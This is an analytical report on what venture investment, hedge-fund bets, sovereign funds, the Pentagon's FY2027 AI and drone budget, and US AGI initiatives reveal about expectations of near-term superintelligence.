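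### Why the totals disagree

Several firms' totals for venture funding over the same nine months differ by tens of billions of dollars. In the table, KPMG's total comes from newmoney's *KPMG* (2026), Crunchbase's from National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), and Tracxn's from ETV Bharat's *India AI Funding Nearly Doubles To Record $1.6 Billion In Jan-Sep 2026* (2026).

| Who counted | Area | All start-ups, January–September 2026 | AI companies |
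|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | World | $728.3 billion | |
| CB Insights | World | $698.3 billion | $495.5 billion |
| Crunchbase | World | $679 billion | |
| Tracxn | World | | $383.5 billion |
| PitchBook-NVCA | United States | $515.8 billion | About $427 billion |

PitchBook's AI funding figure for the United States is higher than Tracxn's for the whole world, partly because it is hard to decide which companies count as AI. Lists of the largest AI rounds include Waymo (Alphabet's driverless-taxi business) and Databricks (which sells data software), though neither is trying to build AGI.

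The firms also define start-ups differently. CB Insights' list of Europe's largest rounds in the third quarter includes Liverpool Football Club. CB Insights' worldwide total for that quarter was $28 billion higher than Crunchbase's, but their AI totals were close, at $103.3 billion for CB Insights and $102 billion for Crunchbase, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026).

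Figures for 2025 also vary because they count different kinds of investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI at $344.7 billion, including private equity, while the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, counts $270 billion of venture money. Stanford's larger total of $581.7 billion for "corporate investment" adds takeovers, minority stakes and public share sales. Takeover money goes to the old shareholders, who may spend it on anything, so that total is a poor measure of spending to build AI.

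Anthropic's $65 billion round in May included $15 billion that investors had promised earlier, as PitchBook-NVCA notes. Adding the full $65 billion to a total that already includes the promise would count $15 billion twice.

The money also comes from fewer independent investors than the totals suggest. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026) attributes 87.9% of the value of American AI deals to corporate investors, although that figure probably includes the full value of any round a corporation joined. Nvidia alone invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, and many of those companies buy its chips.

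### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case of investors paying for technology that does not yet exist. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024. The company said it would release no products until it had developed superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report. SSI then had about 20 employees, and investors were putting in $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, six times that of the previous September.

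SSI was valued at $32 billion by April 2025. It had raised more than $3 billion from investors including Greenoaks Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital before Nvidia joined them in July 2026, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Nvidia and SSI did not disclose the size of Nvidia's investment, but *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) puts it at $5 billion. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave SSI's total fundraising as $7 billion, which is less than the sum of the earlier $3 billion and Nvidia's reported $5 billion. Nvidia may be paying in stages, or one of the figures may be wrong.

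Nvidia's investment in SSI is better evidence than most, because Nvidia has expert staff and saw the research before investing. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to the deal only after getting "rare access" to work that SSI keeps secret.

But Nvidia also gained a customer. SSI had been using chips from Google, whose parent Alphabet is another of its investors. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI now plans to expand its computing tenfold within 12 months with Nvidia's help. As with Amazon's stake in OpenAI, profit on chip sales to SSI would reduce what Nvidia stands to lose. The deal also draws a well-known laboratory away from a rival chip designer.

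SSI's refusal to sell anything is some evidence that its founder expects superintelligence, since an ordinary business would want revenue. But SSI gives up much less by refusing than Anthropic would, because Anthropic already has customers. With 20 employees and $3 billion, SSI can go a long time without sales. The refusal probably also helps it recruit researchers who don't want to work on products.

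Globes reported on 26 August 2026 that SSI could be about to unveil its first product, which the article's headline calls a language model. If SSI starts selling a model that falls short of superintelligence, it will have abandoned its original plan. That would be some evidence that Sutskever expects superintelligence later than he did in 2024, though he might instead need customers to help pay for ten times as much computing.

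A language model would be a surprising first product, because Sutskever doubts that today's language models lead to superintelligence. According to 余, he thinks that making them larger brings diminishing returns and that they generalise poorly, doing very well on particular tasks but failing when the setting changes. He wants to find a learning method closer to the brain's.

### Other young laboratories

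The Insider describes SSI as one of the "neolabs", new companies that pursue research they think OpenAI and Anthropic have missed. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded with other former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. This seed round, normally the first money a start-up raises from professional investors, was roughly 600 times the size of the American median. Physical Intelligence, which is building general-purpose AI for robots, raised $600 million that November at a valuation of $5.6 billion.

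If these valuations include the new money, $2 billion bought about 17% of Thinking Machines but less than 7% of SSI. Investors therefore paid two and a half times as much for each percent of SSI, which had promised to sell nothing. They may have thought superintelligence was worth more than anything Thinking Machines would make, or they may have been paying for Sutskever, who had helped create the technology behind ChatGPT.

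Some investors back laboratories with opposing theories. If Sutskever is right, the approach behind most of OpenAI's progress will stop producing gains. Nvidia has invested in SSI and put $30 billion into OpenAI, so it can't be certain that either theory is correct. It will do well if any approach that needs a lot of its chips succeeds.

### What a valuation reveals

A valuation can be turned into a probability, but only with assumptions about what success would be worth. Suppose investors value a laboratory at $32 billion today and require a return of 30% a year, because most start-ups fail. In five years, the laboratory has to be worth on average

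32 × 1.3⁵ ≈ $119 billion.

Suppose also that it will either be worth $10 trillion by then or nothing at all. The investors break even if the chance of success is

119 / 10,000 ≈ 1.2%.

So an investor could pay $32 billion for SSI while thinking it almost 99% likely to fail. If issuing new shares halved current investors' percentage stakes, the chance of success needed to justify that price would double to 2.4%, which is still small.

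The result depends on what counts as success:

| Value of the laboratory if it succeeds | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1.2% |
| $1.5 trillion | 8% |
| $500 billion | 24% |
| $119 billion | 100% |

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, based on revenue from ordinary customers. An investor who gives SSI an 8% chance of becoming another Anthropic can therefore justify SSI's valuation without believing in a singularity. A valuation depends on both the chance of success and the size of the payoff, and nobody can work out either one from the price alone.

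Valuations also overstate what investors as a group have paid. PitchBook-NVCA warns that the published figure usually reflects the highest price in a round, though some investors pay less.

### Getting paid without superintelligence

An investor can profit from a laboratory without waiting five years to find out whether it succeeds, by selling shares to another investor at a higher price. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in about seven months, though it had no product. If its early backers could have sold their shares at the new price, they would have received more than six times what they invested.

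Larger companies sometimes buy a laboratory mainly for its researchers, or hire the researchers and pay to license its technology. According to Stanford HAI, Google hired key staff in July 2025 from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to use some of its technology. Because researchers are in such demand, a laboratory may still be worth billions even if its research has failed.

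Venture investors also usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. SSI's terms aren't public, but an example shows how much this right can matter. Suppose an investor pays $2 billion for 6.25% of a laboratory valued at $32 billion, and investors have put in a total of $5 billion. A year later, either the share price doubles and the investor sells for $4 billion, or the research fails and a larger company buys the laboratory for $8 billion to get its staff.

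With ordinary shares, the investor would receive 6.25% of the $8 billion, or $0.5 billion. With preferred shares, the $8 billion would be enough to repay all the investors, so this one would get the full $2 billion back and lose only a year's return, even though the laboratory had lost three-quarters of its value.

To earn 30%, the investor needs $2.6 billion on average. If p is the chance that the price doubles, ordinary shares require

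4p + 0.5(1 − p) = 2.6, so p = 60%.

Preferred shares require

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2.6, so p = 30%.

The right to be repaid first halves the chance of a price rise that the investor needs. Neither calculation includes any chance of superintelligence.

Investors cannot always resell their shares. About 34% of the 100 most valuable private companies have arranged sales of existing shares, against 1.1% of all venture-backed companies, according to CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026). Prices also fall when new investors stop coming. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021, at the end of the previous boom, now sell at an average discount of 59.1%, according to Dina's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026). If every investor plans to sell to another, the last one loses money unless there is a real business, but the early investors can profit without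 believing there will be one.

### A fund that bets on early AGI

Some investors say they expect AI to start improving itself soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Weeks later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI would soon need enormous amounts of chips, electricity and data centres. He then started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was beginning.

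The fund gained 193% in 2025 and another 439% in the first half of 2026. By early July it had about $45 billion, including loans and stakes in private companies. Its original money would have grown to only

225 million × 2.93 × 5.39 ≈ $3.6 billion,

so most of the $45 billion came from new investors and lenders. They may have shared Aschenbrenner's view of AI, or they may have wanted a share of a 193% return.

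American investment managers above a certain size must report their US-listed shares and some options every quarter on Form 13F. Aschenbrenner's filings show that he mostly bought shares in companies that supply the building boom. A filing published in May 2026 also showed large hedges that would gain if shares in the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom fell, according to Der Aktionär's *Nvidia* (2026). Before July, more than half of the fund's major public holdings were in makers of memory chips such as Sandisk and Micron, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*. It also held Bloom Energy, which makes power equipment, and Nebius, which rents out AI computing.

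Those shares fell in July. The fund had bought about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own capital, so a 25% fall would have wiped out that capital, and a fall of about 17% was enough to cause its 67% loss that month. Its banks demanded more collateral. On 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the shares in a single block, on a day when many of them rose by 20% or more.

By the end of September Aschenbrenner was buying again, this time without loans. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) lists the fund's holdings from its latest filing:

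| Holding on 30 September 2026 | What the company does | Reported value | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharonAI | Rents out AI computing | $441 million | Shares |
| Bloom Energy | Makes power equipment | $389 million | Call options |
| Nebius | Rents out AI computing | $333 million | Call options |
| Sandisk | Makes memory chips | $183 million | Call options |
| Roundhill Memory ETF | Invests in memory-chip companies | $140 million | Call options |
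| CleanSpark, IREN and Bitdeer | Mine bitcoin and run data centres | $81 million | Shares |
| Fermi | Develops power for data centres | $11 million | Shares |

A call option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The option values in the table are those of the underlying shares, and the fund will have paid much less for the options. The fund owned only about $533 million of listed shares, roughly 5% of the approximately $10 billion it had left after the July sale. Most of the rest was in private companies, which don't appear on Form 13F.

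The filing therefore leaves out the fund's stake in Anthropic, which was still a private company on 30 September. Anthropic is the holding in which Aschenbrenner has most confidence, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Hedgefonds von Aschenbrenner verliert stark, bleibt aber profitabel* (2026). The form also omits cash, loans and short positions, which are bets that a share will fall. It can arrive 45 days after the quarter ends, and a list of this fund's shares at the end of June would have been out of date by the end of July.

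The holdings in the table would do well in any long building boom, with or without a singularity. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that all of them fell after 30 September and that SharonAI lost 58% in October. The filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them when they fell.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for Anthropic are much closer to a bet on a singularity. His fund projects that Anthropic's sales could reach a rate of $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or $420 billion on more restrictive assumptions, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). Even the lower figure would require sales to grow fivefold in 14 months from October's rate of $81 billion. Stock market analysts expect revenue of $130 billion for the whole of 2027. He also warns that superintelligence could destroy the advantages of Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft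 and Apple, which few people would predict if they expected only an ordinary AI boom.

Aschenbrenner's borrowing is further evidence that he was sincere. An investor who thinks AI will eventually transform the economy can wait through a bad month, but one who borrows this heavily also needs to be right about the timing. Aschenbrenner now writes that being too early is the same as being wrong, and he has stopped borrowing even though he says the opportunities are the best the fund has seen. The size of his bet therefore changed a great deal without any apparent change in his opinion of AI.

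The fund Situational Awareness shows that some investors are betting large sums on an early singularity. But its $45 billion in July, much of it borrowed, was only 6% of what the five largest data-centre builders are on course to spend this year.

### State funds from the Gulf and Singapore

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, have become important backers of American AI laboratories. The American venture industry's trade association lists them with hedge funds and corporations among the non-traditional investors that provide a growing share of start-up money (NVCA 2026). MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI and other partners in launching Stargate in January 2025. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, was a lead investor in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

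Financial returns are an obvious reason for these investments. State funds can wait longer than most venture funds, which normally have to return money to their investors after about ten years. A state fund can therefore reasonably accept the same valuation even if it expects AI to pay off slowly.

Gulf states also invest to diversify, because their governments depend heavily on oil and gas. AI shares could also protect a fund against damage that AI does to its other investments. For example, a fund with $1 trillion might put $10 billion into laboratories. If AI transforms the economy, that stake might become worth $200 billion while the fund's other $990 billion loses 20%, or $198 billion. The $190 billion gain would cover nearly all the loss. If the laboratories fail, the fund loses 1% of its money. A cautious manager could therefore make this investment while thinking the transformation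 unlikely.

Gulf governments also want advanced chips for data centres at home. In May 2025, for example, Amazon's cloud business and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced a $5 billion plan for AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. Gulf governments need American permission to import the best chips, and investing in American laboratories and data centres may help them get it. Like Amazon's investment in OpenAI, an investment made partly for chips and political goodwill is weaker evidence of what the investor expects AI to become.

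## The Pentagon's AI and autonomy budget

In April 2026 the US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, the year that began on 1 October. That was 44% more than it received for 2026. People who think the armed forces expect AI to transform war very soon often point to three sums in the request. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that develops and buys drones, would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before. Another $58.5 billion is listed for AI and for joint command and control, the systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. "Next generation technology and autonomy" would get $102.5 billion.

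These are requests, and by early December Congress had granted almost none of the money. The drone office's share is also only about 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion that the administration wants for national defence, which includes some spending outside the department.

### Which sums overlap

Adding the three sums gives $215.6 billion, nearly twice what the department asked for, because much of the money appears under two names. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $102.5 billion into four parts:

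| Part of the $102.5 billion | Amount | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | In the DAWG's $54.6 billion |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure, or the "AI Arsenal" | $46.0 billion | In the $58.5 billion for AI and command and control |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Unclear; the details are classified |
| Extra money for AI "Pace Setting Projects" | $0.5 billion | Unclear |

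The DAWG's total includes another $1.0 billion, and the AI and command total includes another $12.5 billion. Counting each dollar once gives

102.5 + 1.0 + 12.5 = $116 billion.

If the two small items at the bottom of the table are already part of the $12.5 billion, the true total is about $113 billion.

The drone figures overlap too. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones. These total $74.6 billion, but $53.6 billion of that is the same Drone Dominance money. The other $21 billion matches a sum that officials described separately at their April briefing, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). With all the drone money included, the request for AI and autonomy is at most $137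 billion, or about 9% of the department's total request.

The department was already buying drones through other offices, so the proposed growth of about 240-fold in the DAWG's budget exaggerates any sudden change of mind about AI. For fiscal 2026 the department sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, or $16.5 billion in all. The new request is about four and a half times that total. That is still an extraordinary increase for one year, although the new request also covers supplies and training that the old total may have left out.

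### What the drone money would buy

The DAWG took over Replicator, a programme begun under President Biden to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in battle. The Drone Dominance money has five parts:

| Purpose | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $16.9 billion | Unmanned systems for the air, land, sea surface and underwater |
| Counter-drone defences | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and other protection at more than 250 sites |
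| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let unmanned systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Training, personnel, exercises and maintenance |

Software for making the machines more autonomous accounts for only about 8% of the total. Most of the rest goes to equipment and the sites and people needed to use it. The department is also paying to train human operators, planners and commanders, so it evidently doesn't expect the machines to operate on their own soon.

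An earlier purchase shows how simple many of these drones are. In December 2025 the department launched a $1 billion programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That is roughly $2,900 each. At the same price, $16.9 billion would buy nearly six million, though the department also wants larger machines such as unmanned boats. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has spoken of moving from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. Buying weapons in such numbers depends much more on cheap manufacturing than on a breakthrough in AI.

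Jules Hurst, who then ran the department's budget office, told reporters in April that the $70 billion for drones and counter-drone systems was "all going into existing systems and technologies". This seems to conflict with the budget accounts, because the DAWG's entire request is for research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with him, said the department can buy equipment with research money and doesn't want to keep buying one design forever, because drones change within weeks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that Hurst described the DAWG as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' products and gives them feedback. Both officials were describing steady improvement of machines that already work.

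Officials asking Congress for this much money have a reason to make it sound safe. But recent wars give the department good reasons to want these weapons whatever it thinks about advanced AI. Whitney pointed to Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers. The United States also used up many of its missiles in its 2026 war with Iran, so it would want cheaper ways to shoot down drones even if AI never improved again. Defense Daily's *Concerns Raised At SASC Hearing On Unobligated Reconciliation Funds* reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the country had lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025.

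### The AI Arsenal

The $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal looks more like a bet on future AI, because it would buy general-purpose computing. The plan has three tiers. Secure government data centres would hold the largest machines, including a "strategic training core". Regional centres would sit beside military commands in the United States and abroad, and troops in the field would have computers in containers. Intelligence agencies would share the system, and commercial data centres would supply extra capacity when needed.

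Some reports give much smaller figures. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the Arsenal at $29.5 billion. Its tables cover only purchases and research, so the missing $16.5 billion may be for construction and running costs. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion request under a single line of the purchasing budget. That line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026.

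The department's main argument for the Arsenal is efficiency. Different parts of the armed forces have been buying separate clusters of AI chips as they needed them, which the department calls inefficient and too expensive to continue. A shared system would avoid duplication and let the government negotiate as one large customer. An official told DefenseScoop that the Arsenal was a way "to maximize federal buying power" and build a strategic advantage. Any large organisation with scattered computers could make the same efficiency argument.

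But in the overview book, the department also writes of winning "the AI arms race" and says the Arsenal will ensure a "permanent strategic advantage". The second phrase is weak evidence that the department expects recursive self-improvement. Someone who expected it might well hope for a permanent advantage, but the department writes about many programmes this way. In the same book, it promises an "enduring advantage" from a five-year, $1.3 billion programme to make chemicals and materials with living organisms.

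The amount of computing is modest by commercial standards. The department's $46 billion is meant to last several years, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital expenditure in about 20 days. Anthropic alone owes about $70 billion for computing in the year to September 2027. The department is planning a far smaller computer system than those of the companies it buys from, which would be odd if it expected the largest system to decide the balance of power. It may expect to use the companies' systems in an emergency, but that would be a reason to negotiate for access, and the Arsenal's government-owned computers would add little to the companies' capacity.

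Of the $58.5 billion for AI and command systems, only $2.2 billion is for developing new AI methods and capabilities. Anthropic spent more than twice that on computing for research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The department wants to spend $6.8 billion, three times the amount for research, on fitting AI into existing equipment and office work. Another $2.3 billion is for the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets and make decisions, and the Joint Fires Network, which helps different forces coordinate attacks.

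The department says only that the $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" will speed up "disruptive capabilities", so a programme built around superintelligence cannot be ruled out. But this item is less than 0.2% of the department's request, and secrecy is normal for new weapons.

### Why most of the money needs a separate bill

US government spending is either discretionary or mandatory. Congress grants discretionary money through yearly appropriations acts, while mandatory money comes from other laws. Most mandatory spending pays for benefits such as pensions, but Congress can also fund weapons this way. The administration asked for $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion in mandatory money for the Pentagon.

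It wanted to pass the mandatory part through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Republicans could therefore have passed the $350 billion without Democratic votes, as they did with about $150 billion for defence in 2025.

| Item | In the regular request | Needs a separate bill |
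|---|---|---|
| DAWG | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion |
| AI Arsenal | None | $46.0 billion |

Hurst gave several reasons for requesting the money this way. The department would have more freedom to decide when to commit it, and some items were one-time increases. He also thought flexible funding was more suitable where technology was changing quickly, as with the DAWG and the Golden Dome missile defence system.

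The department's choice of funding is evidence about how soon it expects AI to transform war. If it expected AI to make war unrecognisable within two or three years, it would be risky to put 98% of its main drone budget and all of its AI Arsenal funding in a bill that might never pass. Breaking Defense called the plan a gamble in April because Republicans could lose control of Congress in the November elections.

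However, the department also put $47 billion for munitions in the same bill, although it urgently needed to replace missiles. It may have hoped that popular items would persuade Congress to pass the whole package. The department therefore seems to have given AI the same high priority as missiles, which doesn't suggest that it expects AI to make missiles obsolete soon.

A department that expects dramatic change may also prefer flexible money, because it doesn't know which systems will exist in 2028 and would like to wait before signing contracts. But flexibility has slowed previous spending. In July, senators complained that the department had not committed most of its $153 billion in mandatory money, Defense Daily reports. That money covered all kinds of defence spending, and the article doesn't include the share for AI.

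Hegseth calls the request a "one-time" investment, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). That fits badly with a belief that AI will soon improve at an ever faster rate, because a military that believed this would expect to replace its systems constantly and need more money each year. But calling an expense "one-time" also makes it easier for Congress to approve, so the phrase may be weak evidence of his plans for later years.

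### What Congress has granted

By 3 December 2026, Congress had not approved the $53.6 billion for drones or the $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal, and it had not finished the regular defence budget. A temporary law was keeping government spending close to 2026 levels until 11 December. The 2026 level for the DAWG was $225.9 million a year.

Bills in the House and Senate indicate what Congress might eventually grant. Each chamber writes an authorisation bill, which sets policy and permits spending, and an appropriations bill, which provides the money. The versions that the Congressional Research Service examined in September all gave the DAWG only the $1.0 billion in the regular request. They included nothing for the AI Arsenal because the department had requested no regular money for it. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed the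 DAWG first among the programmes that would lose the most if the separate bill failed.

The Senate's authorisation bill would withhold some of the DAWG's money until the department submits overdue reports. The same provision would limit spending on Hegseth's travel.

In November Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee released a more generous draft, summarised in *Defense, 2027*. The draft moves nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into the regular budget. It includes $3 billion more for the DAWG and $2 billion more for a task force that defends against drones, and spreads this money across the armed services. If the $3 billion comes on top of the original $1 billion, the DAWG's programmes would have about $4 billion, which is 18 times what the DAWG received in 2026 but only 7% of what the department wanted.

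The separate bill has met resistance in Congress. The House passed a budget plan that allowed only $60 billion of mandatory money for defence, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, and the Senate had not acted on it by October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Some of the strongest opposition came from Republicans. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said in June that another such bill was "not an option". House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. They objected to the procedure because they thought regular purchases belonged in regular budgets.

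Democrats then won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). After that, Republicans will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill by themselves. Hegseth had promised in October to keep pursuing at least $350 billion whatever the election result.

In late November the White House prepared for further budget delays by sending Congress a list of programmes that would need special treatment if temporary funding continued until 31 March. According to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the list includes $5 billion for Golden Dome, more than $20 billion for submarines, an extra $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme, and permission to start building a new battleship. Akin's summary mentions neither drones nor AI computing. It may leave out smaller items,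 but an administration that thought a four-month delay in military AI would be disastrous would probably have made funding for it one of the main requests.

Congress's behaviour is also evidence about what its members expect. Legislators in both parties have had access to briefings on AI, and they have so far offered the DAWG a few billion dollars and the AI Arsenal nothing. Much of this reflects disputes over procedure and the size of the overall defence budget. Still, few legislators seem to think the country must have the Arsenal within a year or two, whatever it costs.

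### Planning for AI and expecting it

Armed forces spend heavily to prepare for events they hope will never happen. The same request includes $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, more than it includes for AI and command systems, but few people would take this as a prediction of nuclear war. Military budgets depend on how much harm an event would do as well as how likely it is.

A simple example shows how a small chance could justify the AI Arsenal. Suppose falling behind China in military AI would do harm worth $1.45 trillion, equal to the department's whole request for a year. The Arsenal would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of that by

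46 / 1,450 ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

An official could accept this reasoning and still think that China was unlikely to get ahead, and that a singularity was even less likely. The harm might come from ordinary improvements in targeting, hacking and logistics.

Evidence that the department expects much more powerful AI soon would have to come from plans that make sense only in that case. The funded parts of its January 2026 AI strategy contain few such plans. The budget request sets aside $500 million for the strategy's Pace Setting Projects, which would use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance, and are also meant to show that the department can adopt technology faster. The overview book describes the goal as an "AI-first" organisation, a phrase many companies use to mean only that staff should try AI before older methods.

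The department relies on commercial laboratories for the most advanced models. It offers their products to all its staff through its GenAI.mil service and plans to keep adding the latest models. The department is therefore a customer for frontier AI, while the laboratories decide how much to invest in the next generation.

The Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems, and Anthropic warned investors about the dispute in its prospectus. The dispute is compatible with very different expectations about AI. Defence officials who thought Anthropic might build self-improving AI within two years would be taking a great risk by driving it away, unless they expected its rivals to succeed just as soon. But officials who expected AI to become decisive might be especially unwilling to depend on a company they couldn't control.

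Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave more direct evidence when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May. He said American AI had a "six to 12 month lead" over China's and that "maybe we could extend it" by staying ahead on chips, power, innovation and investment, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which is training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one.

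Michael described the lead of six to twelve months as something to maintain and perhaps lengthen, as an official might talk about a lead in submarines or satellites. He did not argue that it could be decisive, which it could be if AI research were about to speed itself up. His worry about distillation also suggests that he, like Patel, expects rivals to keep catching up. He was more alarmed by what copied models could do in the wrong hands, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons.

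He did expect technology to change quickly. Senator Joni Ernst asked him whether the department's policy on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023, could keep up with the DAWG and AI-driven targeting. He said it "absolutely needs updating" and would have to change more often in future. His examples were machines to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that could hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Both are difficult to engineer, but neither requires AGI.

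Hegseth's largest planned organisational change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, has a similar timescale. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have unusual powers to buy its own equipment. The target date for opening it is 1 October 2027, although Hegseth thinks it could be ready earlier. The Senate Armed Services Committee has written a bill that would permit such a command. A command of this rank is meant to last, so the plan shows that Hegseth expects unmanned weapons to be important for a long time, with generals and ordinary military organisations still directing them.

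The rest of the budget includes many weapons that will take years to build and decades to justify their cost. The department wants $16 billion for one Columbia-class nuclear submarine, $4.6 billion for Ford-class aircraft carriers and $1.8 billion to begin work on a new class of battleship. It also wants to finish upgrading a group of F-35 fighters in 2030 instead of 2031. Officials confident of superintelligence by 2028 would have reason to doubt whether any of these designs would still be useful. They might continue the programs anyway, because shipyards and members of Congress resist cancellations, and because submarines would be valuable if the forecast were wrong.

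Michael has suggested that the department would give up some of these weapons if it had to. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that he described the choice as balancing a portfolio, with fewer "exquisite weapons and systems" in exchange for keeping cheap autonomous ones. That sacrifice would be a better sign of conviction than asking Congress for extra money. But according to MeriTalk, Hurst has also accepted that some priorities might have to wait until fiscal 2028. The department has yet to announce which expensive weapons it would cut.

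## The White House, the Energy Department and proposals for a Manhattan Project

The Pentagon has asked Congress for drones and computers. In November 2024 an official commission asked Congress to pay for AGI.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations that month. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reports. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition is closer to superintelligence. They wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies. They did not specify a sum or a date.

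The commissioners relied mainly on rivalry with China. They wrote that the two countries were "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but this comparison covered several technologies, with each country ahead in some. It doesn't show that either was close to AGI, or even that China was racing to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, argued that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. That argument applies equally to earlier technologies such as radio, so it doesn't by itself show that he expected AGI soon.

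Critics objected that the commission had offered very little evidence for such a drastic step, and that an arms race was about the least safe way to develop AGI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and two co-authors argued in March 2025 that an open American bid for superintelligence would give China a reason to sabotage it. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would bring decisive power, so they disputed the commission's strategy more than its view of what AI might become.

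Two of the commissioners were still promoting the idea in a February interview with Axios (2025), when both parties were keen to outcompete China. Two years after the report, Congress has not created the programme. Commissioners can recommend a project without having to fund it, so their proposal is much better evidence of what some well-connected people thought was worth trying than of what the government expected.

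### The Genesis Mission

President Trump made the same comparison a year later. On 24 November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science, and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

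Trump told the department to build a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers would train AI models on the data. AI agents would then test hypotheses and automate parts of research, sometimes by directing experiments in robotic laboratories. The department had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

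Trump's executive order made the work depend, in seven places, on money that Congress had granted or would grant. Most executive orders include this condition because a president can't spend money without Congress's approval, but it means the order itself provided no money.

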